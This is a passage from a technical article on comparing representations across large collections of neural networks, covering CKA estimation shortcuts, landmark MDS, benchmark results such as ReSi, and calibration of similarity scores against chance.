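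The Nyström method, which LES uses to estimate eigenvalues, can also fill in the missing scores. Let P be the 50 by 50 table of scores among the references and R the 50 by 2,350 table of scores between the references and the other representations. The estimate for the unmeasured part is

RᵀP⁻¹R

where P⁻¹ corrects for the overlap between references that resemble each other. *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the estimate is exact if the rank of the full table is no more than the number of references and P is invertible. The full table must have no negative eigenvalues. A table of CKA scores meets this requirement, because each score is an inner product between two normalised Gram matrices.

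For CKA, self-similarity provides a check on the estimates. Every representation has a CKA of 1 with itself, so any shortfall in the estimate shows how much of that representation is not captured by the references. In the example above, references A and C capture B completely, giving it an estimated self-similarity of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If A were the only reference, C's estimated self-similarity would be 0. *On landmark selection and sampling in high-dimensional data analysis* (2009) expresses the errors as a table called a Schur complement, which has no negative eigenvalues. The error for any pair is therefore at most the square root of the product of their shortfalls. For example, if the shortfalls are 0.04 and 0.09, the error is at most 0.06.

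Procrustes distances call for landmark MDS instead, which *Online landmark replacement for out-of-sample dimensionality reduction methods* (2023) reviews. It has three steps:

1. Square the distances among the references, subtract row and column means, and multiply by −½.
2. Find this table's positive eigenvalues λₖ and their eigenvectors uₖ. The references' coordinates along axis k are √λₖ × uₖ.
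3. Place each other model at uₖ · (a − δ)/(2√λₖ) along axis k, where δ lists its squared distances to the references and a lists each reference's average squared distance to all the references.

Adding a model later takes only 50 comparisons per layer, one with each reference, and doesn't change the rest of the map. The number of references must exceed the number of dimensions, so 50 would be a sensible starting point for a 20-dimensional map.

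The choice of references matters more when the collection is uneven. If 90 of 100 models are checkpoints of one training run, a random sample will contain few of the other 10. *Diverse Landmark Sampling from Determinantal Point Processes for Scalable Manifold Learning* (2015) proposes sampling that favours varied references. With CKA, a simpler option is to add references one at a time, always choosing the representation with the largest shortfall. This takes no extra comparisons, since each new reference must be compared with every representation anyway.

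Here, all the useful savings from the Nyström method come from not having to fill the whole table. In most applications, the method also saves the work of decomposing a very large table, but decomposing a 2,400 by 2,400 table takes only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, fewer than a single Procrustes comparison.

### Finding neighbours without measuring every distance

A researcher who only wants the nearest neighbours of one model can use the triangle inequality to rule out candidates. If the model is 0.3 from a reference and a candidate is 0.9 from the same reference, the two must be at least 0.6 apart. A search that has already found a neighbour at 0.4 can skip that candidate. With several references, each gives a lower bound on the distance, and the search uses the largest.

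This works only with a true metric, and 1 − CKA is not one. Under 1 − CKA, C is 1.00 from A and 0.29 from B, so the triangle inequality would put A and B at least 0.71 apart. They are actually 0.29 apart, so the search could skip B, A's nearest neighbour. Using the angle arccos(CKA) as the distance gives a correct lower bound of 45°.

Even with a metric, the saving depends on how much the distances vary. If all the models are between 0.9 and 1.1 apart, no lower bound exceeds 0.2, so the search can't rule out anything. This is likely for unrelated models with wide layers. The method works better on a collection with many near-copies.

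Another shortcut is to rank all candidates by their signatures, the random sketches described earlier, and make exact comparisons only with the best 20 for each representation. The running example then needs at most 48,000 exact comparisons. This method may miss a neighbour if its sketch is inaccurate, or if it is close by Procrustes distance but not by CKA.

A search index groups similar vectors in advance so that a query examines only a few groups. This is unnecessary for 2,400 sketches but becomes worthwhile with millions of signatures. The learned vectors of Lin and colleagues would suit such an index because adding a new model requires its weights but no test inputs.

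### Exact coordinates from the Centered Kernel Distance

Some distances allow a map with no distortion at all. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study one of them, the ordinary Euclidean distance between two models' centred Gram matrices after dividing each by its number of units. They call it CKD. Squared distances come from a T by T table G of inner products between these matrices:

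CKD²(s, t) = Gₛₛ + Gₜₜ − 2Gₛₜ

The basic estimate of G never has negative eigenvalues, but it is biased because it includes products of an input or a unit with itself. Leaving out those products removes the bias but can create negative eigenvalues. For example, two models might each have an estimated inner product of 1 with itself and 1.1 with the other. The squared distance between them would then be 1 + 1 − 2.2 = −0.2, which is impossible.

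To repair the estimated table, one finds its eigenvalues, sets the negative ones to zero and rebuilds the table. In the example the eigenvalues are 2.1 and −0.1. Setting −0.1 to zero makes every entry 1.05 and the distance 0. Xiong and colleagues show that the repaired table as a whole is never further from the true one than the original estimate, although the repair makes its individual entries biased.

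The same calculation also gives each model's position on the map. If U holds the eigenvectors and Λ the repaired eigenvalues, row t of UΛ^(1/2) gives the coordinates of model t. The distances between these points are exactly the repaired distances, so any clustering or regression method can use the coordinates without losing information. Plotting them on a page requires a projection to two dimensions, which loses some information.

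### Why Procrustes maps are only approximate

Procrustes distance fits a new rotation for every pair, so there may be no single set of coordinates that reproduces all the distances. Four one-unit models are enough to show this: A and C from above, D with responses (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41), and E with responses (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0). The distances from A to D, D to C, C to E, and E to A are all equal.

In ordinary space, the sum of the squared lengths of a quadrilateral's two diagonals is never more than the sum of the squared lengths of its four sides. The table shows whether three distances follow this rule.

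| Distance | Each side | Each diagonal | Sum of squared sides | Sum of squared diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, tables divided by their norms | 0.77 | 1.41 | 2.34 | 4 |
| Angle of CKA | 60° | 90° | 14,400 | 16,200 |
| √(2 − 2 × CKA) | 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 4 |

No Euclidean map can show Procrustes distance or the angle without distortion, however many dimensions it has. MDS on these distances therefore produces negative eigenvalues even with perfect data, and setting those eigenvalues to zero gives an approximation. With CKD, setting negative eigenvalues to zero removes only estimation errors.

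The last row is the straight-line distance between two normalised Gram matrices, which places the four models at the corners of a square. One can therefore also get exact coordinates from ordinary CKA scores by decomposing the table of scores directly. For most collections of neural networks, this seems preferable to CKD, because CKA ignores isotropic scaling and CKD doesn't.

### A map of four networks and six brain recordings

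Xiong and colleagues used CKD to map four convolutional networks together with recordings from three visual areas (V1, V4 and IT) in each of two macaques. The networks were trained on ImageNet without labels, each with a different amount of random noise added to its activations.

To see how sampling affects the map, ten random sets of units were drawn from each of the ten systems, and all 100 were placed on it. With few images and units, samples of the same system scattered widely, and different systems overlapped. The scatter shrank as the numbers of images and units increased. A sample of 100 images and 100 units gave a better map than a much larger number of images with few units.

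They also measured how well small samples reproduced the order of the distances between systems. CKD did better than CKA, especially with the smallest samples. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the scale of the activations may therefore carry useful information about how the systems are related. But they compared each measure's small-sample rankings with that measure's own full-data ranking, so the test shows which ranking is more stable but doesn't establish which is more meaningful. Differences in scale can also be easy to reproduce simply because nerve impulses and network activations are measured in different units. The networks had trained for only two passes through the data, so the map is better evidence about sampling than about how closely artificial networks resemble brains.

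### One layer or the whole network

All of these methods arrange layers, so a researcher who wants to arrange networks has to decide how to combine each network's layers. The simplest choice is to use one layer per network. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), the ReSi benchmark mainly uses the last hidden layer because it feeds directly into the classifier. This layer is a good choice for explaining predictions, but two networks can have similar final layers even when their earlier layers differ. *From Layers to Networks* instead combines all layers through a diffusion process.

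Another option is to average CKA over every pair of layers from the two networks, as one method in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) does. This works for networks of different depths, but a network no longer scores 1 with itself. For example, if a network has two layers with a CKA of 0.2 to each other, its average with itself is (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.6. A second network whose two layers both match the first network's first layer also scores 0.6 with it, so the average doesn't distinguish the second network from an exact copy of the first.

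The average CKA score over all pairs of layers equals the inner product of the two networks' average normalised Gram matrices. Using the cosine between these average matrices instead restores a score of 1 for identical networks and gives 0.77 for the two different ones. For two networks of 24 layers, the average requires 576 CKA scores, but the cosine requires only one comparison, either of the two average matrices or of two averaged sketches, with each layer's sketch scaled to length 1 before averaging.

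Averaging ignores the order of the layers. Lange and colleagues preserve it by treating each network as a path. They measure each layer's distance from two references, the input pixels and the correct labels, and these distances form the network's profile. After they rescaled the profiles for depth, wide and deep residual networks had nearly the same profiles, while VGG networks, which lack connections that skip layers, had different ones. Two layers can have the same distances to both references and still differ from each other, so matching profiles are weaker evidence of similarity than a direct comparison.

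Changing either the layers or the measure can change the groups. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that different measures often give conflicting results about which models correspond, and clusters models using a table that merges several measures. Merging can hide these conflicts, so clustering with each measure separately first is worthwhile. A group that appears under only one measure may reflect what that measure leaves out.

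## Testing whether a cheap measure can be trusted

A long enough random sketch gives nearly the same scores as exact CKA, including where exact CKA is misleading. A faster measure therefore needs two tests. The first compares its results with those of the slower measure it replaces, which takes only some extra computation. The second checks whether either measure responds to differences that matter, such as differences in what the models get right, and requires models that differ in known ways.

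### Checking a cheap measure against an expensive one

The check doesn't need exact scores for all 2,878,800 pairs of the running example. Four steps are enough:

1. Choose 50 representations at random and compute both measures between these 50 and the whole collection. The landmark method needs the same 118,725 pairs, so one set of Procrustes distances can serve both purposes.
2. Rank the pairs by each measure and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Repeat this within the groups that the study has to tell apart, such as pairs of layers at the same depth.
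3. List the ten nearest neighbours of each of the 50 representations under both measures, and count how many appear on both lists.
4. Find the pairs whose ranks differ most, and look for the cause.

A random sample of pairs is enough for step 2, and computing Procrustes distance for 2,000 pairs takes less than 0.1 per cent of the multiplications needed to run the models. A random sample isn't enough for step 3, because finding a representation's nearest neighbour requires computing its distance to every candidate.

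The more compute-intensive measure is also only an estimate, which limits how well another measure can agree with it. To find that limit, one can compute it on two separate halves of the inputs and correlate the two rankings. If they correlate at 0.95, a faster measure that correlates at 0.94 with the compute-intensive one is doing about as well as it can.

If a sketch disagrees with CKA, making the sketch longer will help. An eigenvalue signature of any length can still disagree with Procrustes distance, because it doesn't record which input produced which representation.

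### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. Models P, Q and R belong to one family, and S and T to another.

| Pair | Exact distance | Cheap distance | Exact rank | Cheap rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P–Q | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1 | 3 |
| P–R | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Q–R | 0.30 | 0.08 | 3 | 1 |
| S–T | 0.35 | 0.15 | 4 | 4 |
| P–S | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5 | 7 |
| P–T | 0.85 | 0.50 | 6 | 5 |
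| Q–S | 0.90 | 0.55 | 7 | 6 |
| Q–T | 0.95 | 0.70 | 8 | 10 |
| R–S | 1.00 | 0.62 | 9 | 8 |
| R–T | 1.05 | 0.65 | 10 | 9 |

The Spearman correlation over all ten pairs is 0.88, but most of that comes from the large gap between the families. Over the four within-family pairs, it is only 0.20. The cheap measure also gets the nearest neighbour wrong for every model except S and T. It would be fine for sorting these models into families, but not for finding a model's closest relative.

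Q–R is a good pair to inspect because the cheap measure ranks it first and the exact measure ranks it third. Suppose one input produces huge activations in both models, and leaving it out raises their cheap distance to 0.16 without changing any other distance. The two measures would then agree on four of the five nearest neighbours.

Ten pairs drawn from five models are not independent observations, because each model appears in four pairs. Ordinary p-values for a correlation across the pairs are therefore too small. Dropping one model at a time shows how much the result depends on each model.

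### Layer matching and tests of behaviour

The layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues (2019), mentioned above, was an early attempt to test measures on a problem with a known answer. The answer is known only if layers at the same depth learn similar things in every copy of a network. Klabunde and colleagues point out that any such test is only as good as its assumption about which representations belong together.

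*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) begins with a similar assumption, that BERT models trained from different random seeds should look similar at the same depth. By PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better on this test. The paper then replaces the assumption with measurements of behaviour.

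CKA did worse when the test removed information. The paper deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a simple classifier (a probe) on what was left to recognise positive and negative film reviews. It then recorded how many components had to go before each measure reported a larger change than a new random seed causes:

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
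|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By the time CKA detected a change, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, because CKA gives heavy weight to the largest directions.

The second part needs no assumption about which layers should match. It takes the representation with the highest accuracy as a reference, measures every other representation's distance from it, and correlates those distances with the differences in accuracy. The Spearman correlations were:

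| What varies between the models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth, BERT | Question answering, by probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Film reviews, by probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | HANS, a test of misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
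| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed, ResNet-14 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes distance is always the best measure or close to it. The HANS result is the most interesting because distances computed on ordinary inputs partly predicted accuracy on unusual ones. The last three rows show that matching exact CKA isn't always enough, because if exact CKA hardly tracks a behaviour, a sketch that reproduces it perfectly won't track that behaviour either.

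### The ReSi benchmark

ReSi, the benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues, is much broader. It applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. Its six tests each have an expected result:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Similarity falls as the difference in two models' accuracy grows |
| Output | Similarity falls as their individual predictions diverge |
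| Label randomisation | Models trained on equally scrambled labels resemble each other most |
| Shortcuts | Models trained with equally reliable artificial clues to the label resemble each other most |
| Augmentation | Models trained on equally altered inputs resemble each other most |
| Layer order | Similarity falls as two layers of one network get further apart |

No measure ranks first in every domain. The table shows where nine of the 24 measures place in each domain, by median rank, and their average time per comparison. Distance correlation works like CKA but starts from distances between inputs instead of inner products.

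| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision | Seconds, BERT | Seconds, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 | 0.11 | 5.2 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, Jaccard | 7 | 12 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 | 8.5 | 12.6 |
| SVCCA | 19 | 8 | 22 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| PWCCA | 22 | 17 | 16 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
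| IMD | 17 | 21 | 17 | 164 | 742 |
| Magnitude difference | 23 | 22 | 21 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The fastest measure, magnitude difference, ranks near the bottom everywhere. It reduces each representation to a single statistic, and the two other measures of that type don't do much better. IMD, the only multi-number signature from the earlier section that ReSi includes, also ranks low. It looks very slow too, but its times presumably include recomputing both signatures for every pair, whereas a study of many models would compute each signature once. Klabunde and colleagues also caution that the times come from different machines and data sets.

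CKA, distance correlation and neighbour lists are among the strongest measures, and all three suit large collections. Distance correlation is in the top three in every domain, though its rank, like that of most measures, varies a lot from test to test. ReSi doesn't include LES or random sketches, but a sketch should do about as well as CKA, apart from its sampling error.

A measure can rank well overall and still fail on one architecture. In the label test on ImageNet-100 (100 classes of ImageNet photographs), CKA scored pairs from the same group above pairs from different groups in every comparison for five convolutional networks. For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, it did so only half the time, while IMD, which ranks low overall, was right every time. All the tests use classifiers, and all but the layer-order test use only the last hidden layer, so the ranks are weak evidence about middle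 layers or about models that generate text.

### Comparing whole networks by diffusion

*From Layers to Networks* uses ReSi to test measures that combine several layers before comparing two networks. Let K be a layer's centred Gram matrix. The method first turns it into

P = (1/n) × (table of ones) + αK

where α is small enough that no entry is negative. Each row of P then adds up to 1, so its entries can serve as the probabilities of moving from one input to another in a random walk. Multiplying the matrices of several layers describes a walk that takes one step in each layer. Two inputs are strongly connected only if a chain of similar inputs links them through all the layers. The measure AD-CKA applies the CKA formula to these products, and AD-DistCorr does the same with distance correlation.

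Each row and column of K sums to zero, so the terms that mix K with the table of ones vanish. After centring, AD-CKA is therefore the CKA formula applied to the product of the layers' Gram matrices. The product puts even more weight on large directions than CKA does. A pattern with a tenth of the leading pattern's variance in each of five layers has a hundred-thousandth of the leading pattern's weight in the product. Long products also become numerically unstable, and the paper's main tests never combine more than eight layers.

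A simpler variant, multi-scale CKA, uses only one layer and multiplies its matrix by itself. The table compares these measures with the best of ReSi's 24 baselines in each setting. The scores are correlations with differences in accuracy or output. SST-2 contains film reviews, MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and SmolLM2 is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Setting | AD-CKA | AD-DistCorr | Multi-scale CKA | Best baseline |
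|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, accuracy | 0.43 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.35 |
| SmolLM2, SST-2, accuracy | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT, SST-2, output | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM2, SST-2, output | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet-100, accuracy | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| VGG11, ImageNet-100, accuracy | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| BERT, MNLI, accuracy | −0.09 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
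| SmolLM2, MNLI, output | −0.31 | −0.34 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

The measure's advantage over the baselines is real but fragile. Each correlation covers 45 pairs made from only ten models, so differences of a few hundredths between correlations are not meaningful. The paper also uses different layers for different tests. For BERT, it combines layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 to predict accuracy but only layers 11 and 12 to predict output. The baselines had no comparable choice of layers, and the measure's advantage disappears on MNLI.

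The antonym test in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* gives better evidence because AD-CKA used all eight layers of a smaller BERT model, so there was no choice of layers to make. AD-CKA reached a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes distance.

The paper reports no running times, only that a single modest graphics card is enough. Multiplying two Gram matrices takes n³ multiplications, or 10¹² in the running example. Combining five layers therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² per network, including computing the Gram matrices, and 6 × 10¹⁴ for 100 networks. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the computation needed to run the models. Comparing each pair of networks then takes only n² multiplications. The average computation per pair is therefore high for a single pair but low for a large collection, provided there is room to store an 800 MB matrix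 for each network at the paper's 64-bit precision.

### When a few inputs decide the score

A single unusual input can make CKA badly wrong in either direction. The first row of this table takes the two one-unit models from the section on signatures and adds a fifth input, to which both respond with 10. In the second row, the models agree on the four original inputs and only one responds to the fifth:

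| Responses of the first model | Responses of the second model | CKA on four inputs | CKA on five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1, 10) | (1, −1, 1, −1, 10) | 0 | 0.91 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1, 10) | 1 | 0.05 |

The first row is a false positive, since the models still group the four original inputs in unrelated ways. The second is a false negative, since they agree on everything except one input. A neighbour score with one neighbour per input would change by at most 0.2 in either case, because only the new input's neighbour list changes.

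Real networks have the same problem. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) recounts that studies using CKA often found long runs of layers that looked almost identical. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) traced this mainly to a few dominant inputs, and Davari and colleagues (2023) worked out the theory. Massive activations in language models are an obvious risk when each row is one token.

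Islam and colleagues also tested a milder case, in which two clusters of points keep their shape but move apart. CKA fell as the gap grew, while measures based on neighbours levelled off at a higher score. CKA isn't obviously wrong here, since the distances did change. Whether the lower score counts as a false negative depends on whether the gap matters to the study.

The simplest check is to recompute the score without the 1 per cent of inputs that have the longest centred activation vectors. With sketches, this requires a second signature built without those inputs.

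### Similarity by chance

Unrelated representations rarely have a CKA of exactly 0. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance similarity grows with the ratio of a layer's width to the number of inputs. The paper measures it by shuffling one model's inputs, so that matching rows no longer describe the same input, and recomputing CKA.

For linear CKA, the average over all possible shuffles has an exact formula:

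average chance CKA = √(D_X × D_Y) / (n − 1), where D_X = (tr K)² / ‖K‖²

D_X is roughly the number of directions that share the variance, and it is 1 if a single direction has all of it. For the one-unit models on four inputs, the formula gives 1/3, which is correct because a third of all shuffles give a CKA of 1 and the rest give 0. Since a CKA of 1 occurs that often by chance, it would be very weak evidence that two of these models are similar.

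With 10,000 inputs and 4,096 independent units of equal variance, chance CKA is 0.29. If about 20 directions shared nearly all the variance, it would be only 0.002. Chance CKA therefore depends less on a layer's width than on how many directions carry its variance, and baselines will be uneven across a collection where that number varies widely. Neighbour scores avoid this problem because, at any width, their chance level is the number of neighbours divided by one less than the number of inputs.

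Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffles into a correction. They compute 200 shuffled scores, add the real one, and take the 191st smallest of the 201 values as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the real score doesn't exceed τ. To take invented numbers, a wide pair with a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 gets 0.17, while a narrow pair with a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10 gets 0.33. The wide pair looked more similar before calibration and looks less similar after it. On independent random data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width tested.

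Many studies compare all the layers of two models and report only the highest score, which is a second source of inflation. Two models with 24 layers each produce 576 scores, and deeper models produce more. To correct for this, one has to apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, find the highest score, repeat this 200 times, and use those 200 maxima to set the threshold. Calibrating each of the 576 scores separately doesn't correct for picking the highest.

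Passing this test shows only that two models are not completely unrelated. Two image networks could pass it even if they shared only a response to brightness. The shuffles also assume that inputs are interchangeable, so when each row represents one token, the shuffle should move each text as a whole.

With stored Gram matrices, calibrating all 2,878,800 pairs with 200 shuffles each takes 5.8 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, 200 times as many as the original comparisons. The smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is 1/201. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction that Gröger and colleagues use for multiple tests, no pair could then count as significant unless about a tenth of all pairs reached that minimum. It makes more sense to use the formula for all pairs and shuffle only the few that a conclusion depends on.

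### What calibration does to claims of convergence

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models become more alike as they grow, even when one handles text and another images. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they correlated the similarity between language and vision models with the ability of the language model:

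| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Much of the apparent convergence in CKA therefore came from wider layers and from searching over more layers. The agreement on neighbours remained after calibration, and it also appeared between language models and the larger video models. But RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the distances between close inputs, showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how near they are.

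This seems a fair reading of the data, though correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are not zero. The result also comes from comparing text models with image or video models, so it is weak evidence about pairs of language models, whose true similarity is usually far above chance.

### The case for keeping CKA

Users of CKA can address the problem of width with an existing bias-corrected version. Gröger and colleagues report that it closely matches their calibration. The problem therefore mainly affects the basic estimator, and it shrinks as inputs are added. Correcting the bias doesn't help with the search over layers, which needs its own calibration whatever the measure.

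CKA also has a good record on language models, where it came first in the ReSi benchmark. Islam and colleagues reran part of that benchmark with several competing measures, including a neighbour-based one of their own. CKA with an RBF kernel was again the clear winner on text, though their measure did better on images.

The other two complaints cannot be answered this way. CKA will still miss changes in low-variance directions, and a few extreme inputs can still dominate it. Both problems are easy to detect with the checks below, so they don't necessarily rule out using CKA.

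| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models score well above 0 | Too few inputs for the number of directions in use | Shuffle one model's inputs, or use bias-corrected CKA |
| Larger models look more alike | Chance similarity, or a search over more layers | Calibrate the statistic that the study reports, with one shuffle for all layers |
| The score changes when a few inputs are left out | Outlying inputs | Remove the longest 1 per cent of activation vectors |
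| CKA stays high while accuracy falls | Changes in small directions | Compute Procrustes distance |
| Different seeds look further apart than distant layers | Too much weight on noisy directions | Compare with CKA or Procrustes distance |
| Rankings agree but nearest neighbours don't | Large gaps between groups dominate the correlation | Correlate within each group |
| Two halves of a sketch disagree | Too few random vectors | Double the length |
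| Shuffling the inputs doesn't change the score | The signature ignores which input is which | Use a sketch or neighbour lists |
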